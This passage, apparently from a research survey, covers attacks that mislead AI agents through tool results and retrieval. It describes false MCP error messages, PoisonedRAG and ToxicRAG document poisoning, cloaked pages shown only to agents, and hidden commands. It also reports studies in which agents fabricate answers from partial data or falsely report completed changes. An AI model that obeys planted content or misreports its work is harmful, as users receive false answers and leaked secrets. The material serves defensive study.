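Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this along with 11 other attacks or combinations of attacks in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They assumed the attacker runs an MCP server and has persuaded someone to connect an agent to it, but can't change the model or the user's messages. The benchmark has 65 user tasks, 405 malicious tools and 2,000 test cases. The agents run real tools, and for attacks such as false errors, the researchers checked the agent's workspace afterwards to see whether it had carried out the harmful action.

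Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, false error messages succeeded in 39.21% of cases on average, but the rate was 1.31% for GPT-5 and 85.25% for DeepSeek-V3.1, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. In these tests, the agent had no genuine alternative to the malicious tool. When a genuine tool was available and the malicious one had a similar name, the average fell to 14.62%, because the attack could work only if the agent first chose the malicious tool.

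A model that resists one kind of false reply can still be misled by another. In another test, the malicious tool replied that it was no longer available and named a replacement, which then asked for information it did not need. GPT-5, which had ignored nearly all the false errors, followed the redirection and handed over the information in 75% of cases. The average across all ten models was 53.75%.

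Both rates measure whether an agent follows an instruction in a tool's reply, so they can't stand in for an adoption rate.

### What each attacker can change

The table compares the positions, using the tissue catalogue where possible. An attacker in none of these positions may still be able to plant a false document for an uncompromised search tool to find.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can change | What the agent sees |
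|---|---|---|
| Router between the agent and the model | Tool calls on the way to the harness; tool results and instructions on the way to the model | A valid call that the model did not write, or an ordinary result with 20 in place of 60 |
| Server that provides the tool | The tool's description, its code and every result it returns | The approved tool and an ordinary result, or an error message that asks for another action |
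| Third-party script on a page that offers tools | Which tools are on the list, and what their names and descriptions say | A tool with the expected name, or a new tool that looks like a required step |
| Another tool in the agent's collection, called before the genuine one | The request that the genuine tool receives | A correct answer from the real catalogue, but to a question about mouse samples |
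| Another tool in the agent's collection, called after the genuine one | The result that the agent goes on to use | The correct 60, followed by a "checked" result of 20 |

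## How do the wrong documents reach the model?

An attacker who controls no router, server or tool can still plant a false document where an agent's search will find it. The search software works as designed and returns the false document along with genuine ones. A search can also return a wrong document by accident, such as when its index is out of date.

### Two conditions for a planted document

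Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a planted text to succeed. Under the retrieval condition, the text must rank among the *k* texts that the search returns for a question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. For a question *Q*, a false answer *R*, a collection *D* and a planted text *P*:

Retrieval: *P* ∈ top-k(*Q*, *D* ∪ {*P*})

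Generation: LLM(*Q*, *P*) = *R*

The generation condition tests *P* on its own. In a real search, *P* usually arrives with other documents that may contradict it, so a text that passes this test can still fail.

The conditions can also conflict. A text that only repeats the question will match it very well but contains no claim. When Zou and colleagues planted such texts, they filled all five places in the search results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. False passages without the question filled about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Texts that combined the two did so 97% of the time.

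### A ranking example

Suppose the research institute also has a searchable index of its reports and notices. An agent searches it to find out how many human liver samples the institute holds, and gets back the five documents with the highest similarity scores. The scores below are invented.

| Document | Human liver count | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted notice | 20 | 0.91 | – | 1 |
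| Guide to ordering liver samples | None | 0.86 | 1 | 2 |
| Liver storage instructions | None | 0.84 | 2 | 3 |
| Annual report on human tissue | None | 0.82 | 3 | 4 |
| Mouse liver inventory | None | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Human liver inventory | 60 | 0.78 | 5 | 6 |

The human liver inventory initially ranks fifth because it is mostly a table of sample codes, which resembles the question less than ordinary sentences do. The planted notice pushes it to sixth, so it never reaches the model. The only count of human liver samples in the model's input is now 20. Nobody has changed the inventory or its score, and anyone who opens it will still find the correct number.

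If the inventory had ranked first, a single planted notice would have pushed out the mouse inventory instead, and the model would have read both figures, 60 and 20. An attacker could avoid this by planting five notices that all score higher than the inventory.

### Five planted texts per question

PoisonedRAG plants texts that each have one part that matches a question and another that carries a false claim. In the simplest version, the matching part is the question itself, and a language model writes the part with the false claim.

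Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker can add texts to the collection but can't read it or query the model that answers. In this version of the attack, the attacker doesn't need access to the retriever (the software that scores the documents) but must know the question in advance.

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three standard question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Each set has its own collection of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers planted five texts for each question, and the search returned five texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. The other seven models gave the attacker's answer at least 88% of the time.

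These results are less surprising than the size of the collections suggests. The model read only five texts, and on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of them were planted. The experiment therefore mostly measured what a model does when nearly all its evidence supports the same false answer.

When the search returned 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. But retrieving more texts is not a dependable protection. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) also used 50 retrieved texts and five planted ones, and the attack succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions. The two rates are not directly comparable because *TRIS* used a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

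Zou and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own searches and could search several times. Repeated searching gave some protection, but the agent still adopted the false answer on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the planted texts. After planting the texts, the researchers asked 1,000 other questions. The texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of these and changed none of the answers.

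### Attacks that need only one document

An attacker may be able to add only one document. *PoisonedRAG*'s method works much less well in that case, because one document can't fill the search results and has to compete with documents that give the right answer.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, in which an attacker plants one text per question. The attacker writes the text to describe the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current.

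*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents a more elaborate version. The planted document presents the correct answer as the one people used to accept, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and claims that several institutions now support the false answer. For example, a planted document about who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility* acknowledges that older cast lists name Greg Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts show it was Hugh Grant.

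A false notice about the tissue samples could take the same form, for example by stating that the institute listed 60 human liver samples until a review reclassified 40 of them. If the search also returned the genuine inventory, it would no longer seem to contradict the notice, because an older record should list 60 samples. A genuine correction would look the same. This may be why the method works, but Lu and colleagues did not test the explanation.

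Each attack used one planted document per question. The attacker again knew the question but not the retriever or the model, and couldn't change existing documents. The table shows the range of success rates across four models.

| Attack | Form of the planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one document | The question, then a false claim | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
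| CorruptRAG, fixed template | Old answer marked as outdated | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | The same, in more natural prose | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | Invented evidence and an authority | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | Invented events and several authorities | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Rewriting CorruptRAG's template in natural prose made the attack succeed considerably more often, even though the claim stayed the same. Ranking first mattered less. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded far more often than PoisonedRAG, even though a planted document was the top result for only 47% of questions in the ToxicRAG test, compared with 90% in the PoisonedRAG test.

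The small differences between the best attacks are less certain. Lu and colleagues ran each test once and may not have used the same questions for every attack. ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions in the main test with Llama 3, but on 71% in another test with the same model and retriever. That gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain. All four models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters), so the success rates may not apply to the larger models that many agents use.

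The indexes were also small. The one for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of its passages were false. Passages planted for one question could also take up places in the results for another.

MS-MARCO was a harder test of retrieval, with 9,139 genuine passages. A planted document reached the top five results for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. This suggests that most failed attacks failed because the search left out the planted document, and that the models usually repeated the false claim when the search returned it.

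### Why filters miss natural text

One way to look for planted text is to measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words. For a text of *n* words:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A filter can remove a string of random characters because its perplexity is high. But a passage written by a language model has low perplexity, because it consists mostly of words to which such models assign a high probability. Zou and colleagues found that a filter strict enough to catch most of their planted texts would also remove a large share of the genuine ones. According to Munir and colleagues, planted passages are often more fluent than genuine web text.

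Removing exact duplicates made no difference to PoisonedRAG's success either, because the language model worded each false passage differently.

Xu and colleagues call this problem a signal mismatch, because many defences look for text that stands out from the collection, while attackers write text that fits in. Of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 42 focus mainly on planting content before the search, but only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting the collection.

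A planted text has to match the question and support the attacker's answer, which can make its wording statistically unusual. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that texts planted by the PoisonedRAG attack contain an unusually dense mix of words from the question and the false answer. A genuine page that answers the question directly could have the same feature, so a filter based on it may remove useful documents.

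### Public web pages

The attacks above require someone to add a document to the collection the agent searches. An insider could do this in a company's private index. If the agent searches the web, anyone can easily publish a page, though getting a search engine to return it is harder.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied an attack that avoids this difficulty by adding text to pages that already rank well, such as Reddit threads. They tested three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, between 17% and 23% of the retrieved addresses belonged to sites with user-written content. The same pages often came back for different questions on a topic, so an attacker can target the topic without knowing the exact question.

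The researchers simulated the attack without changing the real web. When a search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words to the short extract that the agent read. The added words recommended an invented product or business. For Co-STORM, one of the three agents, the result follows the same two conditions as PoisonedRAG:

P(report names it) = P(search returns the page) × P(report names it, given the page) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

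The report therefore named the invented product or business in about 31% of all runs. According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted content, but in the main text those figures are the share of reports that named the product when the search returned the altered page.

Longer pages offered little protection. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, in which the added text made up at most 4% of the words, they still named the invented product or business in 30% to 53% of the reports for which the search had returned the thread. The subject mattered more than the length of the page. When the search returned the altered extracts, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 67% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

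All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without planting false content on the live web, but they did count those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so exposure to this attack probably varies widely between products.

There is some evidence of real attempts. After early publicity about the research, a Reddit community for medical supplements recognised it was a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated 460 questions about supplements, and about 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

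A planted page can also influence what the agent looks for next. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pages that introduced an invented measure for comparing products. An agent that accepts the measure may search for each product's score and rank the products by it. In the study's 3,520 simulated runs, which included other attacks and defences, this method made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Given the same number of planted pages or other resources, hidden commands and ordinary promotional pages had almost no effect.

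### Sites that show agents a different page

A website can send one page to people and another to AI agents. This is a form of cloaking, an older trick in which a site shows different content to search engines and people. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) describes sites that recognised search engines' crawlers by their network address or by the browser name in their requests. These sites showed harmless pages to the crawlers and abusive ones to people.

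In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested an internal website that showed a harmful page only to agents. People who opened the page saw ordinary documentation for programmers. When the site detected an agent, it served a version that asked the agent to prove its identity with a secret key from the user's computer. Zychlinski reports that the attack succeeded on the coding tool Cursor with all three models tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

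The demonstration shows that the method can work, but it gives no useful success rate because the paper doesn't report the number of attempts. The demonstration also tested whether an agent would reveal a secret, not whether it would accept a false claim. A site could use the same method to give agents a false number, and this might be easier because the page wouldn't have to persuade the agent to do anything.

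Such a page would be hard for a user to check. The agent could cite the correct address, but a user who followed the citation would see the harmless version. An encrypted connection wouldn't help, because both versions come from the real site.

The site has to recognise the agent first. Some companies publish details that identify their agents, which helps honest websites manage traffic but also makes cloaking easier. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), many other agents use an ordinary browser and can't be distinguished from people by network address and browser name alone. A dishonest site would need other clues, such as how the visitor behaves.

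Sites also treat agents differently for legitimate reasons. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of online shops, notes that one large network blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements if the domain is new to the network. An agent that receives a block page with a success status might mistake it for the page it requested. The study also describes an open-source program that fetches a shop's pages as several AI agents and as a browser, and compares the results. A difference in the results doesn't prove that the site intends to deceive agents.

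A simpler method is to send everyone the same page but hide some of its text from human readers. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested hidden commands that told an agent to recommend a product. Without any added defence, they worked 2.3% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and never with DeepSeek V4 Flash or MiniMax M2.7. Across all the attacks in the study, the average success rates were 31.4%, 20.1% and 17.4% respectively. A model's resistance to hidden commands therefore doesn't show that it will resist other manipulated pages.

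### When retrieval goes wrong by accident

A search can return a misleading document that nobody planted. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions from search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke met both of PoisonedRAG's conditions, because the search retrieved it and the model used it as an answer.

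In the tissue example, an ordinary old document could displace the correct one. Suppose last year's inventory, which lists 52 human liver samples, is still in the index. Its text is almost identical to this year's, so the two have almost the same similarity score. If the old version scores 0.79 and the new one 0.78, the old version takes fifth place and the new one drops to sixth. The score doesn't reflect which version is current. The agent then reports 52, which was correct a year ago.

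The search software reads stored copies of the documents, so an outdated index returns old numbers just as an outdated cache does. Updating the index can also cause trouble if the update adds the new version of a document without deleting the old one. The index then contains two near-duplicates, and a search may return either one.

If a server ignores a search filter, it can return documents that the search should have excluded. Dip and colleagues saw research APIs ignore misnamed filters. An agent that requests only this year's documents may receive last year's inventory if the server ignores the date filter, or another institute's private inventory if it ignores an access filter.

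The wrong documents may all be genuine and accurate for their own date or institution, so checking them for false claims or suspicious wording would find nothing. Repeating the query would probably return the same documents, since the index and scores have not changed. The agent could notice the mistake if each document had a date and an owner attached and the search software passed these on with the text.

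Luo and colleagues' classification includes failures that involve no attacker, because these cause the same harm as attacks and some of the same defences work against them.

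## How do silent failures compare with ordinary errors?

Agents usually notice a failure that comes with an error message but often miss one that doesn't. Researchers have measured the difference by making tools fail on purpose. Their experiments mostly imitate accidents, so they reveal less about attackers, who can choose the false result and when to send it.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared four kinds of tool failure over 1,920 trials. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading account. In each trial, either all the tools worked normally or one of these faults occurred once:

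- The tool timed out.
- The tool disappeared, and a message told the agent that it was unavailable.
- The tool rejected the call because of an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- The tool returned a wrong value in the right format. For example, a number was off by 20% to 60%, or a list lacked one of its items.

The wrong value, which Kraishan calls silent corruption, was the only fault that came without an error message. The analysis covers 1,694 trials and excludes those in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

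To find out whether the agents noticed the faults, Kraishan had another model read the affected tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. This judge was not told which trials contained a fault. It also read trials in which the tool had worked, which gives a false alarm rate.

| What happened | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
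| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% |
| Nothing went wrong | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three faults with an error message 91.3% of the time overall. Each fault requires a different response (trying again, finding another tool or correcting the call), yet agents noticed all three equally often. This suggests that the agents reacted to the error message itself, which takes no knowledge of the task. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as the size of a car's fuel tank or an earlier, longer version of the same list.

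The 58.8% for silent corruption looks better than it is, because agents also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where there were none. If they raise false alarms equally often when a value is corrupt, the share of the remaining trials in which the corruption itself alerted them is:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

The same calculation gives 88% for faults with an error message. Both figures are rough because the judge looked at the midpoint of the fault-free trials, while the corruption in the other trials usually came earlier.

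The detection rates are also somewhat uncertain. With only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate under silent corruption runs from 46% to 71%. The judge agreed with a human reader in 86% of the trials that both assessed. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it.

### Why silent corruption hardly affected recovery

Kraishan also checked whether each trial left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Because models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, the match rate was 59.6% after a timeout, 59.2% after a renamed parameter and 60.4% after silent corruption, all within the normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%.

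The design of the experiment explains why a fault that agents so often miss does so little damage. The corruption happened once, and later calls returned correct results. It also changed only the text that the agent received, while the environment stayed as a successful call would have left it. Kraishan likewise notes that a wrong value that the agent only reads changes its report and not the environment. For example, an agent that read 20 instead of 60 in the tissue catalogue would give its user the wrong number, but it would count as having recovered because the catalogue would be unchanged.

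Kraishan argues that a missing tool has this effect because no retry can bring it back. But Kraishan also writes that calls after a fault behave normally, so it is unclear whether the tool stayed missing. If it did work again later, the low rate would mean that agents believed the message and didn't try the tool again.

Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. But this comparison mixes different faults, and silent corruption is both the hardest to notice and, by this measure, one of the easiest to recover from. Among trials with the same fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. Once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

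After silent corruption, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 22.2% of trials, but they usually changed the arguments. They made three identical calls in a row in only 0.8% of trials. Calling the tool with different arguments doesn't check whether the original call would return the same answer again.

The end state can be wrong if a tool reports a change it didn't make. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an airline tool that reported a successful change to a reservation but left the old one in place. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. They could have looked up the reservation first, but in 57 of the 101 runs they never saw the unchanged record, and in 27 they saw it only after they had relied on the report. In 26 of those 27 runs, the agent had stopped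 endorsing the false claim by the end, though that doesn't mean the customer got the new flight.

### What agents report when a tool fails

An agent can leave everything in order and still give its user a false answer, so it makes sense to check the answers directly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) did this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, with 2,100 runs and nine types of fault. Four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) worked on 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server.

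The researchers compared each final answer with the correct one. They called an answer fabricated if it contained wrong or unsupported values, and an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The table shows six of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed result | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
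| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial results caused the most fabricated answers with every model. In one run, an agent received half the rows it needed and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the real total was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a strong word for this, because the agent correctly added up the rows it received but didn't notice that the rest were missing.

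The 38.3% rate probably understates the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the original result had only one row.

Agents gave a correct answer in only 6.6% of runs with permission errors, far less often than with partial results. But they usually said that they didn't have the data, so the user could look for it elsewhere. An error message can also help an agent fix the problem. The experiment normally prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, although the smallest model barely improved.

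Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The evidence for this ranking is modest, because the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabricated answers and the model explained 3.8%, leaving most of it unexplained. The choice of model still made a large difference, as DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of runs across all faults and the smallest model did so in 25.9%. But when the fault was partial results, even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 27.2% of runs.

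### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on that data without retrying or flagging a problem. An alternative explanation for wrong answers is that agents retry a broken tool several times, run short of steps and then make something up.

The number of repeated calls counts against that alternative. Partial or malformed results occurred in 609 runs, and in 554 of them (91%) the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in a fabricated answer. This doesn't show that more retries would have helped, because only 55 runs repeated the call more than once, and the tool in this experiment returned faulty data on every repeat.

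Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. A partial result never fails visibly, so runs with partial results mostly fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. The gap is therefore not good evidence that persistence makes agents honest. When a tool denied access, the rate of fabricated answers stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried.

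Better evidence comes from a test on 27 tasks that changed only the content of the reply. The same call returned a partial result, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

| Reply to the same call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

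The empty result also came without an error message, but it misled agents far less often than the partial one. The lack of an error message is therefore only part of the problem, because agents also need something plausible to work from before they are misled.

Honest failures were about equally common with all three replies, so the message that data was unavailable mainly led to more correct answers. Every task had another way to reach the answer, and agents presumably looked for it once they knew they needed it. The effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the message, while the smallest Llama model's rate fell from 37% to 33%.

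### Temporary and permanent faults

A retry can succeed only if the fault has gone away. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that varies whether a fault persists separately from whether the agent can see it. The paper calls visible faults explicit and silent ones implicit. A transient fault affects only the first call, while a permanent fault affects every call to the same tool.

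Nine models worked on 400 tasks under each of the four combinations. To recover from a transient fault, an agent had to call the tool again. For a permanent fault, it had to use a different tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem. The table shows the average recovery rates when the prompt warned agents about tool failures. The rates were generally lower without the warning.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
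|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Transient faults give the fairest comparison between silent failures and ordinary errors, because the same remedy works for both. Agents recovered from these faults about three times as often when they received an error. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, mainly because agents also had trouble with those that produced an error.

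The researchers made the implicit faults fairly easy to spot by requiring that each one be detectable by common sense, without any outside check. For example, a shop might have minus five items in stock, or a request for the weather in Beijing might return the weather in Tokyo. The Tokyo reply is an unusually obvious case of silent misdirection. Agents would probably do worse with a count of 150 tissue samples when the answer is 60, because common sense wouldn't reveal the error.

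Kraishan found that silent corruption barely affected recovery, but defined recovery differently from Zhu and colleagues. Kraishan judged recovery by the final state of the environment, while Zhu and colleagues required the agent to work around the fault. Zhu's team also corrupted values that later tools needed, so an error the agent accepted carried over into the next step.

Increasing model size alone may not solve the problem. Among the six open-weight models in the study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in task completion when all tools worked, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults.

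### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Distributed systems engineers classify failures by how the broken part behaves. In a crash fault, the component stops and sends nothing more, while in a Byzantine fault it may send anything, including different answers to different recipients. An agent usually sees a crashed server as a timeout. A well-formed wrong result is a Byzantine fault, even if it comes from a bug rather than an attack.

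The name comes from a thought experiment in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. The paper proves that, without signed messages, no method can guarantee agreement among the loyal generals unless more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

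One traitor among three generals is therefore enough to prevent reliable agreement. If a treacherous commander tells one general to attack and the other to retreat, and the two compare orders, the general told to attack can't tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the other general is lying about his.

In general, a system needs 3*f* + 1 components to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, so it takes four to tolerate one. With digital signatures, 2*f* + 1 are enough, because no component can then misreport what another wrote. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had shown this earlier in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Crash faults also require only 2*f* + 1 components, since a component that has stopped can't mislead the others.

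These numbers apply to systems with several components that should agree. An agent that queries a single tissue catalogue has nothing to compare the answer with. If it queries three catalogues but reaches its model through one malicious router, the router's operator can change all three results before the model reads them.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that takes a majority vote among several agents and treats their errors as crash faults, which keeps the number of agents down to 2*f* + 1. This uses the term loosely, because an agent that gives a wrong answer hasn't stopped. The vote also fails if most of the agents make the same mistake. Even without an attacker, several agents that read the same faulty documentation could all send a misnamed filter and report 150.

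Language models make voting harder in another way. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the classical methods assume that components behave predictably and that others can verify what they do, but a language model's output varies and its reasoning is hard to inspect. In Kraishan's fault-free runs, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in different states more than a third of the time, so a system that treated every disagreement as a fault would raise many false alarms. Tool results are easier to compare, because a catalogue that hasn't changed should return the same count each time.

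### What an attacker can control

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) divides unreliable agents into faulty ones, which follow the rules but make mistakes, and adversarial ones, which break the rules. It assumes the other agents can't tell the two apart. Similarly, an agent can't tell from a single wrong tool result whether a bug or an attacker caused it, but over many results an attacker can do things that a bug can't.

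A bug may produce an absurd value, such as the ChEMBL count that was 691 times too large, but an attacker can choose a believable one. A router's operator can even pick a number that fits everything the agent has seen.

The timing is also up to the attacker. If a tool returns a wrong result at random in 10% of requests, the chance that 50 test requests will produce at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

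The same test would have missed the router in Liu and colleagues' study that changed nothing in its first 50 requests.

Attackers can also single out a victim. If a server ignores a misnamed filter, a colleague who repeats the request will probably get the same wrong count, and the two can investigate it. An attacker can send a false count of 20 to one agent and the correct count of 60 to everyone else, which would make the victim's complaint hard to reproduce. Accidents can also affect a single client, as in the message collision in the MCP software kit, but only by chance.

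An attacker can make repeated answers agree by returning the same value, such as 20, every time, and may also be able to change the records the agent would use to check the answer.

He and colleagues used two DeepSeek models to test how much such agreement matters. Normally, an agent could discover that the tool's claim was false by looking up the underlying record. When the researchers changed the record to match the claim, the number of agents that relied on a false flight change rose from 47 of 56 to all 56. For a false product option in a shop order, it rose from 22 of 25 to all 25. The increases are small because most agents had already accepted the false claims when the record contradicted them.

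This kind of deception takes more work than changing one number. An attacker who has reduced the count of human liver samples from 60 to 20 must also change the reply if the agent asks for all liver samples by species. If the agent can reach the catalogue by a route the attacker doesn't control, it may still find the original count.

None of these experiments tested an attacker who adapts to the agent's actions, and Zhu and colleagues leave malicious faults to future work. The table's usual outcome for deliberate substitution is therefore an inference from how agents handle plausible-looking accidental errors.

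| | Loud error | Accidental silent failure | Deliberate substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signal | An error message | No error message, though the value may be implausible | No error message, and a value chosen to look plausible |
| Effect of a retry | Succeeds if the fault was temporary; otherwise returns another error | Returns the correct result if the fault has cleared, or the same wrong one if the cause remains | Returns whatever the attacker chooses, including the same false value |
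| Pattern over time | Appears in error logs while the fault lasts | Tends to recur under the same conditions | Can begin after testing, stop at any time or affect only one victim |
| Usual outcome | The agent notices, then works around the fault or reports that it lacks the data | The agent often misses the fault and may give a wrong answer | The agent probably gives the attacker's answer, and a repeated request may seem to confirm it |

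## Why do agents accept results they have reason to doubt?

An agent calls a tool because the tool usually has information the model doesn't, so accepting a surprising result is often the right choice. Accepting one is harder to defend when the agent could have answered correctly without the tool, or when something about the result looks wrong.

### When a tool deserves trust

Suppose a model remembers the answer to a question with probability *m*, and a tool returns the correct answer with probability *t*. Their errors are independent, and this time the two disagree, so at most one of them is right. The tool alone is right with probability *t*(1 − *m*) and memory alone with probability *m*(1 − *t*). The odds in favour of the tool are:

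*t*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *t*)]

These odds are greater than 1 whenever *t* is greater than *m*.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, a tool is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that only the tool is right is 0.099, and the probability that only the model is right is 0.009. When they disagree, the odds are therefore 11 to 1 in favor of the tool, and an agent that insisted on its own answer would usually be wrong. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.18, so the model's memory is more likely to be right.

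The answer more likely to be right can still often be wrong. In the second case, there is also a 0.02 probability that both answers are wrong and disagree, assuming two wrong answers never match. This brings the total probability of disagreement to 0.28. Memory is right in 0.18 of that, or about 64% of disagreements. An agent that reports the remembered answer without mentioning the conflict will therefore mislead its user in more than a third of disagreements.

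The agent does not observe *t*, because tool results don't come with an error rate. It can only guess from the kind of tool, and calculators almost never fail. If *m* is 0.93 and the agent assumes that *t* is 0.9999, it will put the odds at about 750 to 1 in the calculator's favor, even if this calculator is broken. An average can also hide a targeted attack, since a router that falsifies one result in a thousand is still 99.9% reliable overall.

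For the count of human liver samples in the tissue catalogue, *m* is close to zero, so almost any tool is more reliable than the agent's memory. The agent therefore needs another reason to doubt the result, such as something in the result itself. If the agent uses a tool to multiply two positive numbers and gets a negative one, the result is wrong however reliable the tool usually is.

### The broken calculator

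Sun and colleagues raised the question in 2024 with a broken calculator. They generated 300 equations with three whole numbers each and gave five models false results, which they made by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign.

With most of these calculator errors, the models were far less accurate than they had been without a calculator, by up to 47%. They tended to copy the false number and make up a justification for it. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did much better when only the sign was wrong.

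The prompt included an instruction to refer to the tool's output but no warning that the output could be wrong, so some of the copying may reflect obedience to the prompt as well as trust in the calculator.

### Fourteen models and three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models as agents that call the tools themselves. The tools were web search, a code executor and a sub-agent, which is another language model that reads a document and reports back. The table gives average results for plausible errors. As before, the override rate covers only questions that the agent can answer correctly without the tool.

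| Tool | Task | Example of a plausible error | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A former German chancellor in place of the current one | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | A paper's central method swapped for a different one | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 300 arithmetic problems | A result up to twice or down to half the true size, sometimes with the wrong sign | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

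For web search, another language model rewrote the results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. It used the same false answer for every search on a question, so searching again would seem to confirm it.

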